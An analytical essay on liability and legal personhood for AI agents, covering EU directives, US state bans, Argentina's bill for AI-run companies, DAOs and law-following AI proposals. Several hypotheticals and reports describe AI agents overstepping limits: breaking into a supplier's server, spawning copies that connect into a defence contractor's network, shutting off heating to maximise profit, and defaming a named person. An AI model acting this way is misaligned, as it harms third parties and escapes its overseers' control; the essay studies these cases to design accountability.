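In 2017 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, warned that people would use electronic persons as liability shields. A business could give a risky job to a robot with its own legal personality, keep the profits and leave the victims to sue the robot. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) defends a form of legal personhood for AI but accepts that this risk is real.

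One of their precedents was the International Tin Council, which a group of states used to support the price of tin. The Council ran up large debts and collapsed in 1985. Because it was a legal person, the debts were its own, and the House of Lords held that the creditors could not collect from the states. Courts can sometimes make the owners of a company pay its debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil, but they rarely do. If a robot had no owner, there would be no one for a court to pursue in this way.

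A liability shield doesn't require a new legal person, though, since the Parliament's list already included limited liability for people who paid into a fund. Members tried to limit this risk by insisting that, except in cases of property damage, victims should not receive less compensation just because a robot caused the harm.

The Commission's advisers, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, rejected electronic persons in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019). Like Chesterman, they imagined a self-driving car that was liable for its own accidents and needed somebody else's money or insurance to pay for them. If that funding didn't cover the damage, victims would try to sue whoever benefited from the car. If it did, victims would receive what they could have had under ordinary rules, so the car's legal personality would make no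 real difference.

This argument is convincing as long as there is somebody to sue. The experts thought there generally would be, and that new laws about people and companies should fill any gaps. They proposed strict liability for operators of technology that can cause serious harm in public places. The operator is whoever both controls the technology's risk and benefits from its use. If a car's owner and the company running its software both fit that description, the one with more control should be liable.

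The experts also wanted businesses to be liable for an autonomous system used in place of a human helper, as they would be for the helper. Courts would judge the system's performance by the standard for humans until machines did the job better, and then by the performance of comparable machines. The furniture maker would be liable for its purchasing agent much as it would be for a clerk.

The Parliament had come to share this view by October 2020, when it asked the Commission for rules on operators' liability and said that AI systems have no legal personality. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, find that the EU's rules on data privacy, liability and cybersecurity now reinforce one another as obstacles to AI personhood. They also think courts are unlikely to grant it without legislation.

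### A company with an AI in charge

The idea still has supporters. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) names several campaign groups and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who wants to allow companies run by AI.

Brensing, an independent researcher, has worked out a detailed European version. His best argument is that responsibility is already divided among developers, operators and data providers, so a victim may have to trace the harm through several companies before finding the right one to sue. If the law required a particular entity to answer for each advanced AI system, the victim would have an obvious defendant. Brensing thinks the 2017 proposal failed partly because it was vague about which robots qualified and had too few safeguards against evasion.

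In his version, an AI system runs the daily business of an operating company, which can own assets, make contracts and be sued. A human-controlled holding company owns the operating company, can veto the AI's decisions or shut it down, and bears the ultimate liability. The operating company has to log its important decisions, publish quarterly reports and undergo annual audits. If it breaks the criminal law, the AI loses its authority immediately. Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus.

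He also argues, as a precaution, that treating a conscious AI as an object could be a grave and irreversible wrong, whereas giving legal status to an AI that feels nothing would do limited harm. This argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal, which deliberately separates legal status from moral status. An AI that could suffer would gain little from a company whose human controller can switch the AI off.

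In May, Bryson (2026) restated the case against AI personhood in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*. She argued that giving legal responsibility to anything people can manufacture and copy quickly would make it "just a vector of power for capital". An owner could create as many responsible entities as it found useful. Bryson also claimed that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer. That claim is less relevant to liability, because companies can be held liable without being our peers.

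Brensing replies that his structure is not a shield, because the holding company remains liable. But under ordinary company law, a parent company does not owe its subsidiary's debts unless it has agreed to pay them. Brensing relies partly on courts piercing the veil, and the holding company could have very little money. Half of the operating company's profits would go to research, legal initiatives and advocacy, and half to its own growth and stability, with nothing reserved for victims.

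A guarantee or compulsory insurance would fix this, but the guarantor or insurer would then be protecting the victim, and it would hardly matter that an AI was in charge. Brensing's scheme also makes the company, rather than the AI, the legal person. Chesterman opposes legal personality for AI at present but accepts that company structures could be useful if any limit on liability is transparent and subject to the usual rules.

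### The directive that Europe abandoned

The Commission never proposed an electronic person. In September 2022 it proposed two directives, one on claims based on fault and the other on defective products. Directives are EU laws that each member state has to write into its own law.

The proposal on fault, the AI Liability Directive, would have kept each country's negligence rules but made cases easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If a victim proved that the defendant had breached a duty meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, a court could also have presumed that the breach led to what the AI did.

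Suppose the hinge supplier proves that the furniture maker carelessly let its agent use any login it found. The supplier would normally also have to prove that tighter permissions would have prevented the break-in, and that proof may depend on how the agent works. Under the proposal, a court could have presumed causation and required the furniture maker to disprove it. Because a purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, the supplier would first have had to show that causation was excessively difficult to prove.

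In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it in October. The supplier would therefore have to rely on national law, which varies across the 27 member states.

### Software becomes a product

The other proposal became law as the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). It replaces rules from 1985 and covers products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. Pizzetti observes in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood* that the EU now treats even the most advanced AI systems as mere products.

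Software is a product under the directive, whether it runs on the customer's device or a remote server, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Developers who share open-source software outside any business are exempt, but a company that builds the software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. American courts are still deciding case by case whether software is a product.

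Manufacturers also remain responsible for software while they can still update it. If they design a product that can learn, they cannot avoid liability by arguing that it learned to do something unexpected. California's AB 316 bars much the same defense.

The directive applies less clearly to what a chatbot tells people, because information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that injured a reader by mistakenly advising people to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could compare a harmful answer to that column. The victim could reply that the newspaper only printed the advice, whereas the software produced it, and that a missing safeguard is a defect in the software.

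### Proving a defect

Suppose an AI system controls a patient's insulin pump and gives an overdose. The legal publisher Chambers explains that claimants must still prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, although manufacturers usually know far more about how their products work. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The court must keep this disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets.

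The court presumes a defect in any of three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- the pump obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If the pump was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. If the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. This could help a great deal in countries such as Germany, where claimants must ordinarily convince the judge that a fact is true, not just probable. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

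The manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The 2019 expert group wanted to remove this defence, but the directive keeps it, though countries can exclude it in some circumstances. AI developers may well try to use it, since nobody fully understands how large models work. But they would have to show that nobody could have found the defect, not just that their own tests missed it.

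### The losses it leaves out

Only human beings can claim under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data, but excludes property used only for work and data used for work even some of the time. If a defective agent wiped a self-employed designer's computer, the designer could claim the cost of recovering family photos but not client files. The designer could not claim for the photos either if a free backup was available to them.

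The directive also excludes purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination. It would therefore do little to help most of the victims in the disputes described so far, even if those disputes had arisen in the EU.

| Loss | Possible claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot | Yes, if a defect caused it |
| An airline passenger's overpayment | No, the loss is purely financial |
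| Job rejections by biased screening software | No, discrimination is excluded |
| The hinge supplier's deleted invoices | No, they are business data |
| Hugging Face's costs after the intrusion | No, the victim is a company |

These victims could still sue under other laws. The abandoned directive on fault might have helped some of them, because it covered more than injury, property and data. The product rules also mostly don't apply to deployers, only to manufacturers, importers and some other suppliers. The furniture maker would be liable as a manufacturer only if it had substantially modified the agent.

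Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025, but it is unclear how many countries will meet the deadline. A victim in a country that misses it generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Courts there must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

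The old rules will continue to apply to products already on the market. A substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules, so developers and victims will probably argue about which updates to an AI model are substantial.

### American laws against AI personhood

While the EU dropped the electronic person, some American states passed laws against the idea. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded much the same things from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, land, plants, bodies of water and the weather. These lists show that legislators were worried about legal rights for nature as well as for machines.

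These three laws mainly stop judges and officials from recognising an AI as a person on their own initiative, and a later legislature could repeal them. They don't change who pays when an AI agent causes harm, because nobody could sue an agent in those states before, and the laws don't make its developer, deployer or user liable instead. They also don't clearly prevent an AI from running a company, because the company would be the legal person.

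An essay in AI Frontiers argues that it is too early for such bans. It says they could leave responsibility gaps open, and that an agent with its own goals might respond to legal incentives. A legislature could close such gaps more simply by making a human or a company liable, and the victim would be more likely to find a defendant who could pay.

Ohio's House Bill 469 would ban giving an AI system "any form of legal personhood", as quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026). As introduced in 2025, the bill would also prevent AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors. It would make the owner or user who employed an AI system responsible for the harm it caused, while developers could be liable for defects.

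The bill does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislative session ends this month. If a court read the bill literally, the furniture maker would be responsible for its agent's break-in even if it had chosen and supervised the agent carefully.

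## Argentina's bill for companies run by AI

Argentina's government wants to allow companies that AI runs without any human staff, whereas Ohio's bill would bar AI systems from serving as company directors. On May 29, 2026, the government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to replace the company law in force since 1972. President Javier Milei promoted the idea in the Financial Times on June 4, calling such a company a "non-human corporation". The company would be the legal person, so it would own the assets, sign the contracts and appear in court as the defendant. The AI would manage the company but have no legal status of its own, unlike the electronic person that the European Parliament once considered.

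### Who owns the company and who runs it

The bill, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), provides for two kinds of company that AI could run. One is the automated company, which Article 14 defines as a company of any type that does its business through AI agents or other autonomous systems and needs no human workers for its ordinary operations. It must put "Automated" in its name, which would at least alert customers, and it is liable with its own assets for harm that its agents cause.

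The other kind is based on the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. A DAO's members hold digital tokens, and software carries out its rules on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls.

Article 1 of the bill requires a company to have at least one founder, which must be a human being or an existing legal person. Human shareholders are optional only in the sense that another company can be the sole shareholder, and a third company can own that one. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that AI agents could own a company with no shareholders at all, but the bill does not allow this. The bill would still change Argentine law, which currently requires at least two members for most companies, according to El Cronista.

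Milei has said the ultimate owners would have to be disclosed, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. The bill also bans hidden partners and people who lend their names to them, and makes both liable without limit.

The bill defines human roles most clearly for the DAO, even though it is meant to be the more autonomous kind. Its administrators must be human, and they are personally liable if they deliberately cause harm, abuse their powers or break the law. A human promoter must sign the founding document. The Next Web describes the promoter's liability as unlimited, but that liability covers only obligations from the founding stage and ends once the company is properly registered. A DAO also needs a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply.

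Article 14 removes the staff from an automated company but does not mention the board. Article 11 requires the main types of company to publish the names of whoever manages them, and neither article settles whether an AI could be listed. The minister behind the bill, Federico Sturzenegger, told senators that software or robots would manage these companies, according to Convergencia Latina's *Lower house approves Super RIGI bill in first vote* (2026). Legal commentators cited by The Next Web think a director who configures or supervises the AI would remain answerable for what it does.

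The founders would need very little money. Current law sets a minimum capital for each type of company, but Article 30 of the bill lets shareholders choose the figure. They have to pay in only a quarter of their cash contributions at the start, unless the bylaws set a different share. Article 14 does not require insurance.

Article 18 generally limits shareholders' losses to the contributions they promised, even if the company runs out of assets and still owes wages or taxes. But if a company's main, continuing business is criminal, a court can liquidate it, and its shareholders then owe its debts unless they prove they acted in good faith.

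### A slow start in Congress

Sturzenegger defended the bill before a Senate committee on June 24 (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026). "Will this work? We don't know," he said, but he thought it was worth trying. The bill then stalled until the governing party revived it in August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). The specialists who addressed the committee that month disagreed about the bill (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026).

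Some of the opposition has little to do with AI. The law firm Marval notes in *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* that, under the bill, public registries could not restrict what the law allows or add conditions to it. In *Resolución Nº 14*, the Senado de la Provincia de Corrientes asked national senators to protect the provinces' powers when they consider the bill. A rival bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, aims to modernise company law while keeping identifiable humans responsible.

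The government's bill was still pending in late September and does not appear to have passed either house since.

### Milei and Harari

The historian Yuval Noah Harari responded to Milei in the Financial Times that human executives can go to prison for their crimes and an AI cannot, so an AI might take risks or exploit loopholes that would frighten a person. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over 'non-human companies' as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* also reports his warning that companies run by AI could become powerful without any human directly responsible for what they do. Milei had compared his plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. Harari replied that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region as a private empire.

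Milei responded on June 18 in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Oficina del Presidente, 2026). He wrote that legal personhood allows an organisation to have a net worth and brings its legal relationships together in one place. He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, the public has a greater need for identifiable assets to claim against. If an AI cheated him, he would rather have "a net worth against which I can establish claim" than no protection. He added that AI-run companies would face the same penalties as any other company.

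Milei also saw a contradiction in Harari's argument. Harari had written that an AI would do everything it could to avoid bankruptcy, because bankruptcy would be like death for it. If so, Milei thought, the AI should be more careful than a human executive, who risks only prison. As for the Dutch East India Company, it could wage war and govern territory because the state had given it those powers, which an ordinary company does not have.

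Milei is right about the Dutch East India Company, but in his main argument he wrongly compares an AI that has a company with an AI that nobody answers for. A business usually already answers for its AI, as Air Canada did for its chatbot, and the victim can claim against everything the business owns. If the business moves the AI into a separate company with little money, the victim may have less to claim against.

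In his Financial Times article, Milei wrote that firms whose AI exercises independent judgement in unpredictable environments cannot exist without limited liability. Investors would be reluctant to risk everything they own on such a system. But limited liability only moves the risk to somebody else. A bank that lends to the company can charge more interest or ask for a personal guarantee, but a stranger whom the company injures had no chance to negotiate.

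The same is true of any small company with human staff, and few people want to abolish those. AI mainly lowers the cost of running one, since a founder who doesn't have to hire anybody can run dozens. Milei expects AI to lead to many small firms rather than a few dominant ones, which he thinks would protect against concentrated power. But this is a drawback for an injured person, because small firms tend to have few assets.

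Harari's point about prison is sound but narrow. A founder who tells an AI to commit fraud can go to prison under existing law. But a company run by AI has no human manager who, told only to make money, would refuse to break the law for fear of prison. Bankruptcy is a poor replacement for that fear because it is the same penalty whether the company causes $200,000 of harm or $10 million, and a failing company has little to lose by gambling.

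Some critics object to giving AI agents legal standing of their own, which the bill would not do. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, and the bill would give them no more than that. The lawyer París (2026), in *Milei's proposal for companies without human staff*, calls giving full legal personality to entities that lack consciousness "a surrender of the law to technology", but ordinary companies already have legal personality without being conscious. Experts who spoke to the news agency EFE were closer to the real problem when they warned of a "laboratory of artificial impunity" (Pessarini, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026).

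### Companies without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law already permits something more radical. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), whose members can arrange its affairs by contract almost as they like. A founder creates an LLC and signs an operating agreement that requires it to do whatever a piece of software decides. The founder then gives the LLC some money and resigns as its only member. This leaves the software in control of a legal person that has no owner, although the software is still not a legal person itself.

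One obstacle is that the model LLC statute many states have used dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override, since the statute does not list it among the rules that founders cannot change. If a court disagreed, the founder could set up two LLCs that own each other, so each always has a member. Critics doubt that judges would accept either approach, because the statute assumes that an operating agreement is an agreement among members. No court appears to have decided the question. Argentina's bill is more cautious than Bayern's reading, because it requires a founder who is a person and nothing in it suggests that the last shareholder can leave.

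Legislatures have also let DAOs become companies. Wyoming has let them register as LLCs since 2021, and its original law allowed a DAO to declare that an algorithm managed it. The Marshall Islands passed a DAO law in 2022. Registration protects members from the organisation's debts, and the lack of that protection mattered for one DAO that had not registered.

### The Ooki DAO judgment

The company bZeroX developed blockchain software that let people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In 2021 its founders handed control of the software to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, whose token holders voted on how to run it. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, the founders hoped this would put the business beyond the reach of regulators.

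The CFTC sued the DAO in September 2022 for illegally offering this kind of trading. The DAO had no office where the papers could be delivered, so the CFTC submitted them through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick held that this was sufficient and that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association, meaning a group of people who act together for a common purpose without forming a company. Nobody defended the DAO in court, and in June 2023 he ordered it to pay $643,542 and banned it from trading.

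The token holders were also at risk. After hackers stole about $55 million from users of the same software, some of the victims brought a separate case, arguing that the token holders were partners in a business. General partners are personally liable for everything the partnership owes. In 2023 another federal judge in California found the argument plausible and let the claim go ahead against several defendants.

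These cases weaken Milei's claim that victims need the law to create a legal person for them to sue. The courts treated Ooki DAO as a defendant even though it had never registered. An unregistered DAO may even be better for victims, because they can try to collect from its members. A statute mainly adds protection for those members.

The judgment is less useful as a precedent for software that acts alone, because Orrick's reasoning depended on there being a group of people who held Ooki DAO's tokens and voted. If Bayern's founder had left a program running with some cryptocurrency and never formed an LLC, there would have been no association to sue. Milei's argument is strongest in that situation, although the founder would be unlikely to register a company for the program voluntarily.

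### Which AI did it?

If an AI-run company is liable, the victim knows whom to sue but may not know which AI made the decision. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that this AI must be identified if the law is to influence its behaviour as well as provide damages.

In a hypothetical case set in 2030, a user lets an AI agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and works with agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

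As in a criminal trial of an AI, a court would have to decide what to hold liable. It could choose the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), but many unrelated businesses may use them. A running copy is another option, but it may exist for only a few minutes and own nothing. The court could also choose the account or company through which the AI acted, which can last and hold money, though a different AI may control it by the time of the judgment.

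A fine deters an AI only if it takes away something the AI needs for its goals, and only if that AI, or another with the same goals, still exists when the fine is due. A copy that expects to be shut down in ten minutes has no reason to avoid a judgment next year, unless somebody else will lose something the copy cares about.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two tasks in identifying AIs. "Thin" identity links each AI action to a responsible human, much as banks have to know who their customers are. "Thick" identity divides AIs into lasting units with consistent goals. The researchers propose doing both through an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which identifiable humans own and AIs run.

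Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate, and the law would recognise an act as the A-corp's only if it carried that certificate. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass on limited powers to other AIs, such as permission to buy up to $500 worth of hinges and nothing else. Every recognised act would therefore be traceable to the owners, who would be responsible if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

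The proposal relies on the AIs' self-interest to establish thick identity. AIs need resources to pursue their goals, and the A-corp would hold those resources. An AI manager would be reluctant to share control with an AI that had different goals, because that AI might spend the A-corp's money on its own goals. A-corps that shared control carelessly would tend to fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with stable goals and to respond rationally to the threat of damages.

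This might work for AIs that plan far ahead and guard their resources, but it is a prediction, and an A-corp could do a lot of damage before the market eliminated it. An AI that expected a large judgment could also spend the money first. The certificate works well for contracts and payments, because the other side can refuse to deal with an AI that doesn't have one. Its more basic limitation is that an AI doesn't need one to break into a server. If the purchasing agent attacked the hinge supplier without using its certificate, the supplier would still have to find out where the attack came from.

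*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem but proposes keeping AI agents as legal objects. Each agent would go on a register that ties it to an identified legal person, who could revoke its authority. Software would check the agent's actions against the applicable law and contracts while the agent works. This provides thin identity without trying to make the agent fear loss.

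A thin notion of AI identity is often enough to establish liability. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face intrusion and other alleged attacks, accusing the company of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. California can prove that claim without determining how many AIs there were or which of the hundreds of agents did what in the intrusion, which would be very hard to work out.

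### Ten million dollars of burst pipes

Suppose a founder in Buenos Aires sets up an automated company with $100,000, and its AI manager runs the heating for apartment buildings in Patagonia. The founder tells the AI to maximise profit. One weekend in July, in the middle of winter, the AI turns off the boilers in some empty buildings to save fuel. The pipes freeze and burst, and the water causes $10 million of damage.

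The apartment owners may win easily if a court considers this a risky activity, because Argentina's civil code imposes strict liability for such activities. But they would collect at most $100,000 from the company, or one cent for every dollar of damage.

The small balance also affects what the AI manager does beforehand. Suppose turning off the boilers saves $20,000 and has a 1% chance of causing the damage. The average harm is $100,000, five times the saving, so a careful manager would leave the boilers on. But the company can lose only about $100,000, so on average the risk costs it $1,000. An AI that maximizes only the company's profits will turn the boilers off.

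| Money available for victims | Share of damage paid | Average cost of the risk to the company | Does turning off the boilers pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 of capital | 1% | $1,000 | Yes |
| $1 million of capital | 10% | $10,000 | Yes |
| $10 million of capital | 100% | $100,000 | No |
| $10 million of insurance, same premium whatever the AI does | 100% | Nothing extra | Yes |
| $10 million of insurance, premium based on the risk | 100% | At least $100,000 | No |

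A minimum capital requirement would have to be large to help. In this example, the AI would leave the boilers on once the company had more than $2 million to lose, but a company with $2 million could still pay for only a fifth of the $10 million in damage. Few people starting a heating business could set aside the full $10 million. The company might also lose the money through ordinary trading before the pipes burst. The Argentine bill instead lets founders choose any amount of capital. Tomeo (2026), in *Milei vs. Harari*, warns against using innovation as an excuse to weaken principles that have worked for decades, and that warning applies well to the rules on capital.

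Compulsory insurance is more promising because the company pays an annual premium instead of locking up $10 million. But the premium has to depend on how the AI behaves. If the insurer charges the same whatever happens to the boilers, the company saves $20,000 and the insurer bears the risk. An insurer would therefore want to read the logs and might refuse to cover any system that can let a building fall below 5°C, which would give the founder a reason to restrict the AI before anything went wrong.

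Insurers may not want to cover AI-run companies at first. They have little experience with AI managers, and the losses could all come at once. If a thousand companies use the same model and an update makes it worse at preventing frost damage, pipes could burst in all their buildings during the same cold weekend. Insurers would probably respond with low limits and many exclusions. Argentina's Congress would also have to write an insurance requirement into law, because the bill would not let provincial registries make insurance a condition of registration.

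The remaining remedy is for a court to disregard the company and make its owners pay. Article 3 of the Poder Ejecutivo Nacional text allows this when someone uses a company to break the law, act in bad faith or frustrate the rights of others, and victims don't have to prove that anyone intended to harm them. This test is fairly generous to victims, but courts must apply it restrictively, and the founder would point out that Article 30 allows any amount of capital. The victims would have a much better case if the company had earned $3 million and the founder had taken out all but $100,000 of it.

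Even if a claim succeeded, the owner held liable might be another company with no money, and the victims would have to make the same argument against that company's owner. The uncertainty also weakens deterrence. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a court will make a wealthy owner pay for everything, the average cost of turning off the boilers rises from $1,000 to about $11,000, still less than the $20,000 it saves.

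The victims can also try to sue people directly. Limited liability protects the founder from the company's debts but not from liability for the founder's own carelessness, and telling an AI to maximise profit from heating without setting a minimum temperature looks careless. The developer might be liable if the AI was defective. If both of them took reasonable care and the AI was not defective, the victims could recover only the company's $100,000.

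## The proposal to give AI agents legal duties without personhood

Argentina's bill would let AI agents run companies, but the companies would owe the legal duties. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI argues for imposing duties on the agents themselves. An agent could then break the law, but it would not need to have rights, own property or pay damages. On a broad definition, anything that owes duties is a legal person. O'Keefe reserves that term for entities with both rights and duties, and calls an entity with only duties a "legal actor".

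In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose imposing legal duties on any AI agent that can reason about the law and change its behaviour accordingly. They point out that the law already separates rights from duties. It protects people in comas, for example, without expecting anything of them. Duties without rights are much rarer, and the historical example is slavery, which they do not want to copy. If a knife could tell that its owner was about to commit murder and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so, even though we do not blame ordinary knives for stabbings.

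### Why an employer's liability depends on the employee's

O'Keefe writes that saying AI systems should follow the law is at present a bit like saying that cows or rocks should, because no law applies to them. This causes a problem for vicarious liability, because an employer is vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrong. Software has no duties to breach, so on this argument a business can't be vicariously liable for what its AI agent does.

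The obstacle is that AI agents have no legal duties, not just that nobody can sue software. In 1928 New York's highest court let a woman sue her husband's employer over his careless driving, even though the law of the time did not let her sue him, because his driving was still wrongful. An AI agent's conduct can't be wrongful in that sense until the law gives the agent a duty.

O'Keefe compares two solutions. Under the "actual" approach, the agent has legal duties. Under the "fictive" approach, saying that an agent broke the law is only shorthand for saying that a human who did the same thing would have broken it. People already talk this way about the King of England, whose actions they can call lawful or unlawful even though he may be immune from prosecution.

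### A false accusation

Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent stops buying from the hinge supplier and emails three other manufacturers to explain why. It says that the supplier's owner, Maria Keller, was convicted of fraud. The woman convicted was someone else with the same name, and the agent never compared their dates of birth. Keller loses customers and sues the furniture maker for defamation. In most American states she would have to show at least negligence about whether the accusation was true.

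If a human clerk had sent the emails, Keller would have a good case. The clerk would have been careless, and the furniture maker would be vicariously liable even if it had trained and supervised the clerk well. When an AI agent sends them, the result depends on whose conduct the court examines.

| What happened | Is the furniture maker liable if the court judges its own conduct? | Is it liable if the court judges the agent's conduct as if a human had done it? |
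|---|---|---|
| The manager told the agent to spread the story, knowing it was false | Yes | Yes |
| The agent confused the two women, and nobody had tested it or read its emails | Yes | Yes |
| The agent confused the two women despite careful testing and supervision | No | Yes |
| The agent relied on an official court record that was itself wrong | No | No |

The rules give different results only when the agent acted carelessly and the people behind it did not. Judging the agent's conduct closes this responsibility gap. It would not make the furniture maker strictly liable, because the company would still win if a careful clerk would have made the same mistake.

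But a legislature could close the gap without giving the agent a duty of its own, by making a business liable whenever its agent does something that would be a civil wrong if an employee did it. The European Commission's expert group proposed roughly this in 2019. O'Keefe thinks giving the agent duties is simpler because courts could then apply vicarious liability without a special rule. But the special rule seems simpler, since adding one sentence to a statute is a smaller change than inventing a new kind of duty-holder. Duties might also not be enough for vicarious liability, because software that owed them would still not have agreed to work for anybody. As Mukherjee and Chang explain, someone becomes another's agent in law only if both consent and the principal has control.

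O'Keefe's stronger argument is about conduct that no human could match. Suppose the purchasing agent had read 12,000 documents that morning, including one that gave the convicted woman's date of birth. A clerk might reasonably have forgotten the date, but an agent with perfect recall could not claim to have forgotten it. Or suppose one copy of the agent read the document and another wrote the emails. A court would have to decide whether to treat the copies as one actor, and asking what a human would have done would help little.

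Courts can adapt the comparison to some extent, as they do when they judge a surgeon by the standards of other surgeons. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest comparing the agent with a reasonable person who has its information and mental abilities. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report another proposal, under which an AI's behaviour would be unreasonable if it causes injuries more often than the average for all humans and AIs doing the same activity. Judges could use either test to decide whether the furniture maker should pay.

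### Agents that refuse illegal orders

The main purpose of the legal-actor proposal is to prevent harm before anyone has to sue. A clerk has no duty to obey a manager who orders a break-in, and would be personally liable for carrying it out. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry about AI agents that do whatever their users want, which they call "AI henchmen". They want the law to require agents in high-stakes settings to refuse both illegal orders and illegal methods of carrying out lawful ones. The purchasing agent that broke into the supplier's server to cut costs would have violated the second requirement.

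Earlier writers often assumed that programmers would have to translate statutes into code. Current models can read the statutes themselves, and by February 2025 OpenAI's published rules required its models to comply with applicable laws. But an agent can understand a law and still break it, as the Hugging Face intrusion suggests.

The case for such agents is strongest in government. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that agents should have to prove they will obey the law before they receive government power. Officials and governments are often immune from damages claims, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak safeguard. A human official may refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an obedient agent would have neither reason to refuse. The longer article therefore recommends testing agents before governments deploy them. It is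 more tentative about requirements for private companies, and mentions disclosure of how reliably an agent follows the law as a milder option.

Proponents compare the proposal to company law. States grant charters only for lawful purposes and can dissolve a company that keeps breaking the law. Directors breach their duties to a company if they deliberately make it break the law. The comparison is useful, although company law has not ended corporate crime.

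Agents that obey the law too strictly would also cause problems. The workshop report notes that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Someone would have to decide how an agent should interpret an ambiguous statute, and developers worried about liability might make their agents refuse many lawful requests.

Whether victims are compensated depends largely on how legislators write the liability rule. One version in *Law-Following AI* makes developers liable if their agent is not law-following, breaches a legal duty and causes harm. Suppose the purchasing agent almost always checks people's identities and failed to do so only with Keller. The developer could argue that the agent is law-following and that this was a rare lapse, so Keller might recover nothing. *Law-Following AI* treats liability for such lapses as a separate question. This version would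 reduce the number of victims, but it would not ensure compensation for those who remain.

They would also consider letting victims recover purely financial losses in negligence when an AI agent caused those losses by acting criminally. This would help the hinge supplier more, because it would remove a large obstacle for both the supplier and Hugging Face.

### Whether a duty without a penalty is empty

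One objection is that an agent with no property and no fear of prison has no reason to care about its duties. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1897 that to know what the law is, you should look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences of breaking it. On that view, a duty is hardly a legal duty if the agent faces no consequences for breaking it.

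In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that enforcement matters more than status. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but they acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent can act with no such person in charge. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) looks for a precedent in Spanish law, which recognises entities without legal personality. For example, an inheritance that no heir has accepted yet can owe tax, but the tax office can collect it from the inheritance, whereas an AI agent has no assets to collect from.

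O'Keefe and his co-authors have two replies. The first relies on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who pointed out that people can accept a rule as a guide to conduct rather than just fear the penalty. Developers can design software to behave as if it accepted a rule, whether or not it can accept anything. This is a fair answer to Holmes if the design works, but if it fails, any victim would still need somebody to pay compensation.

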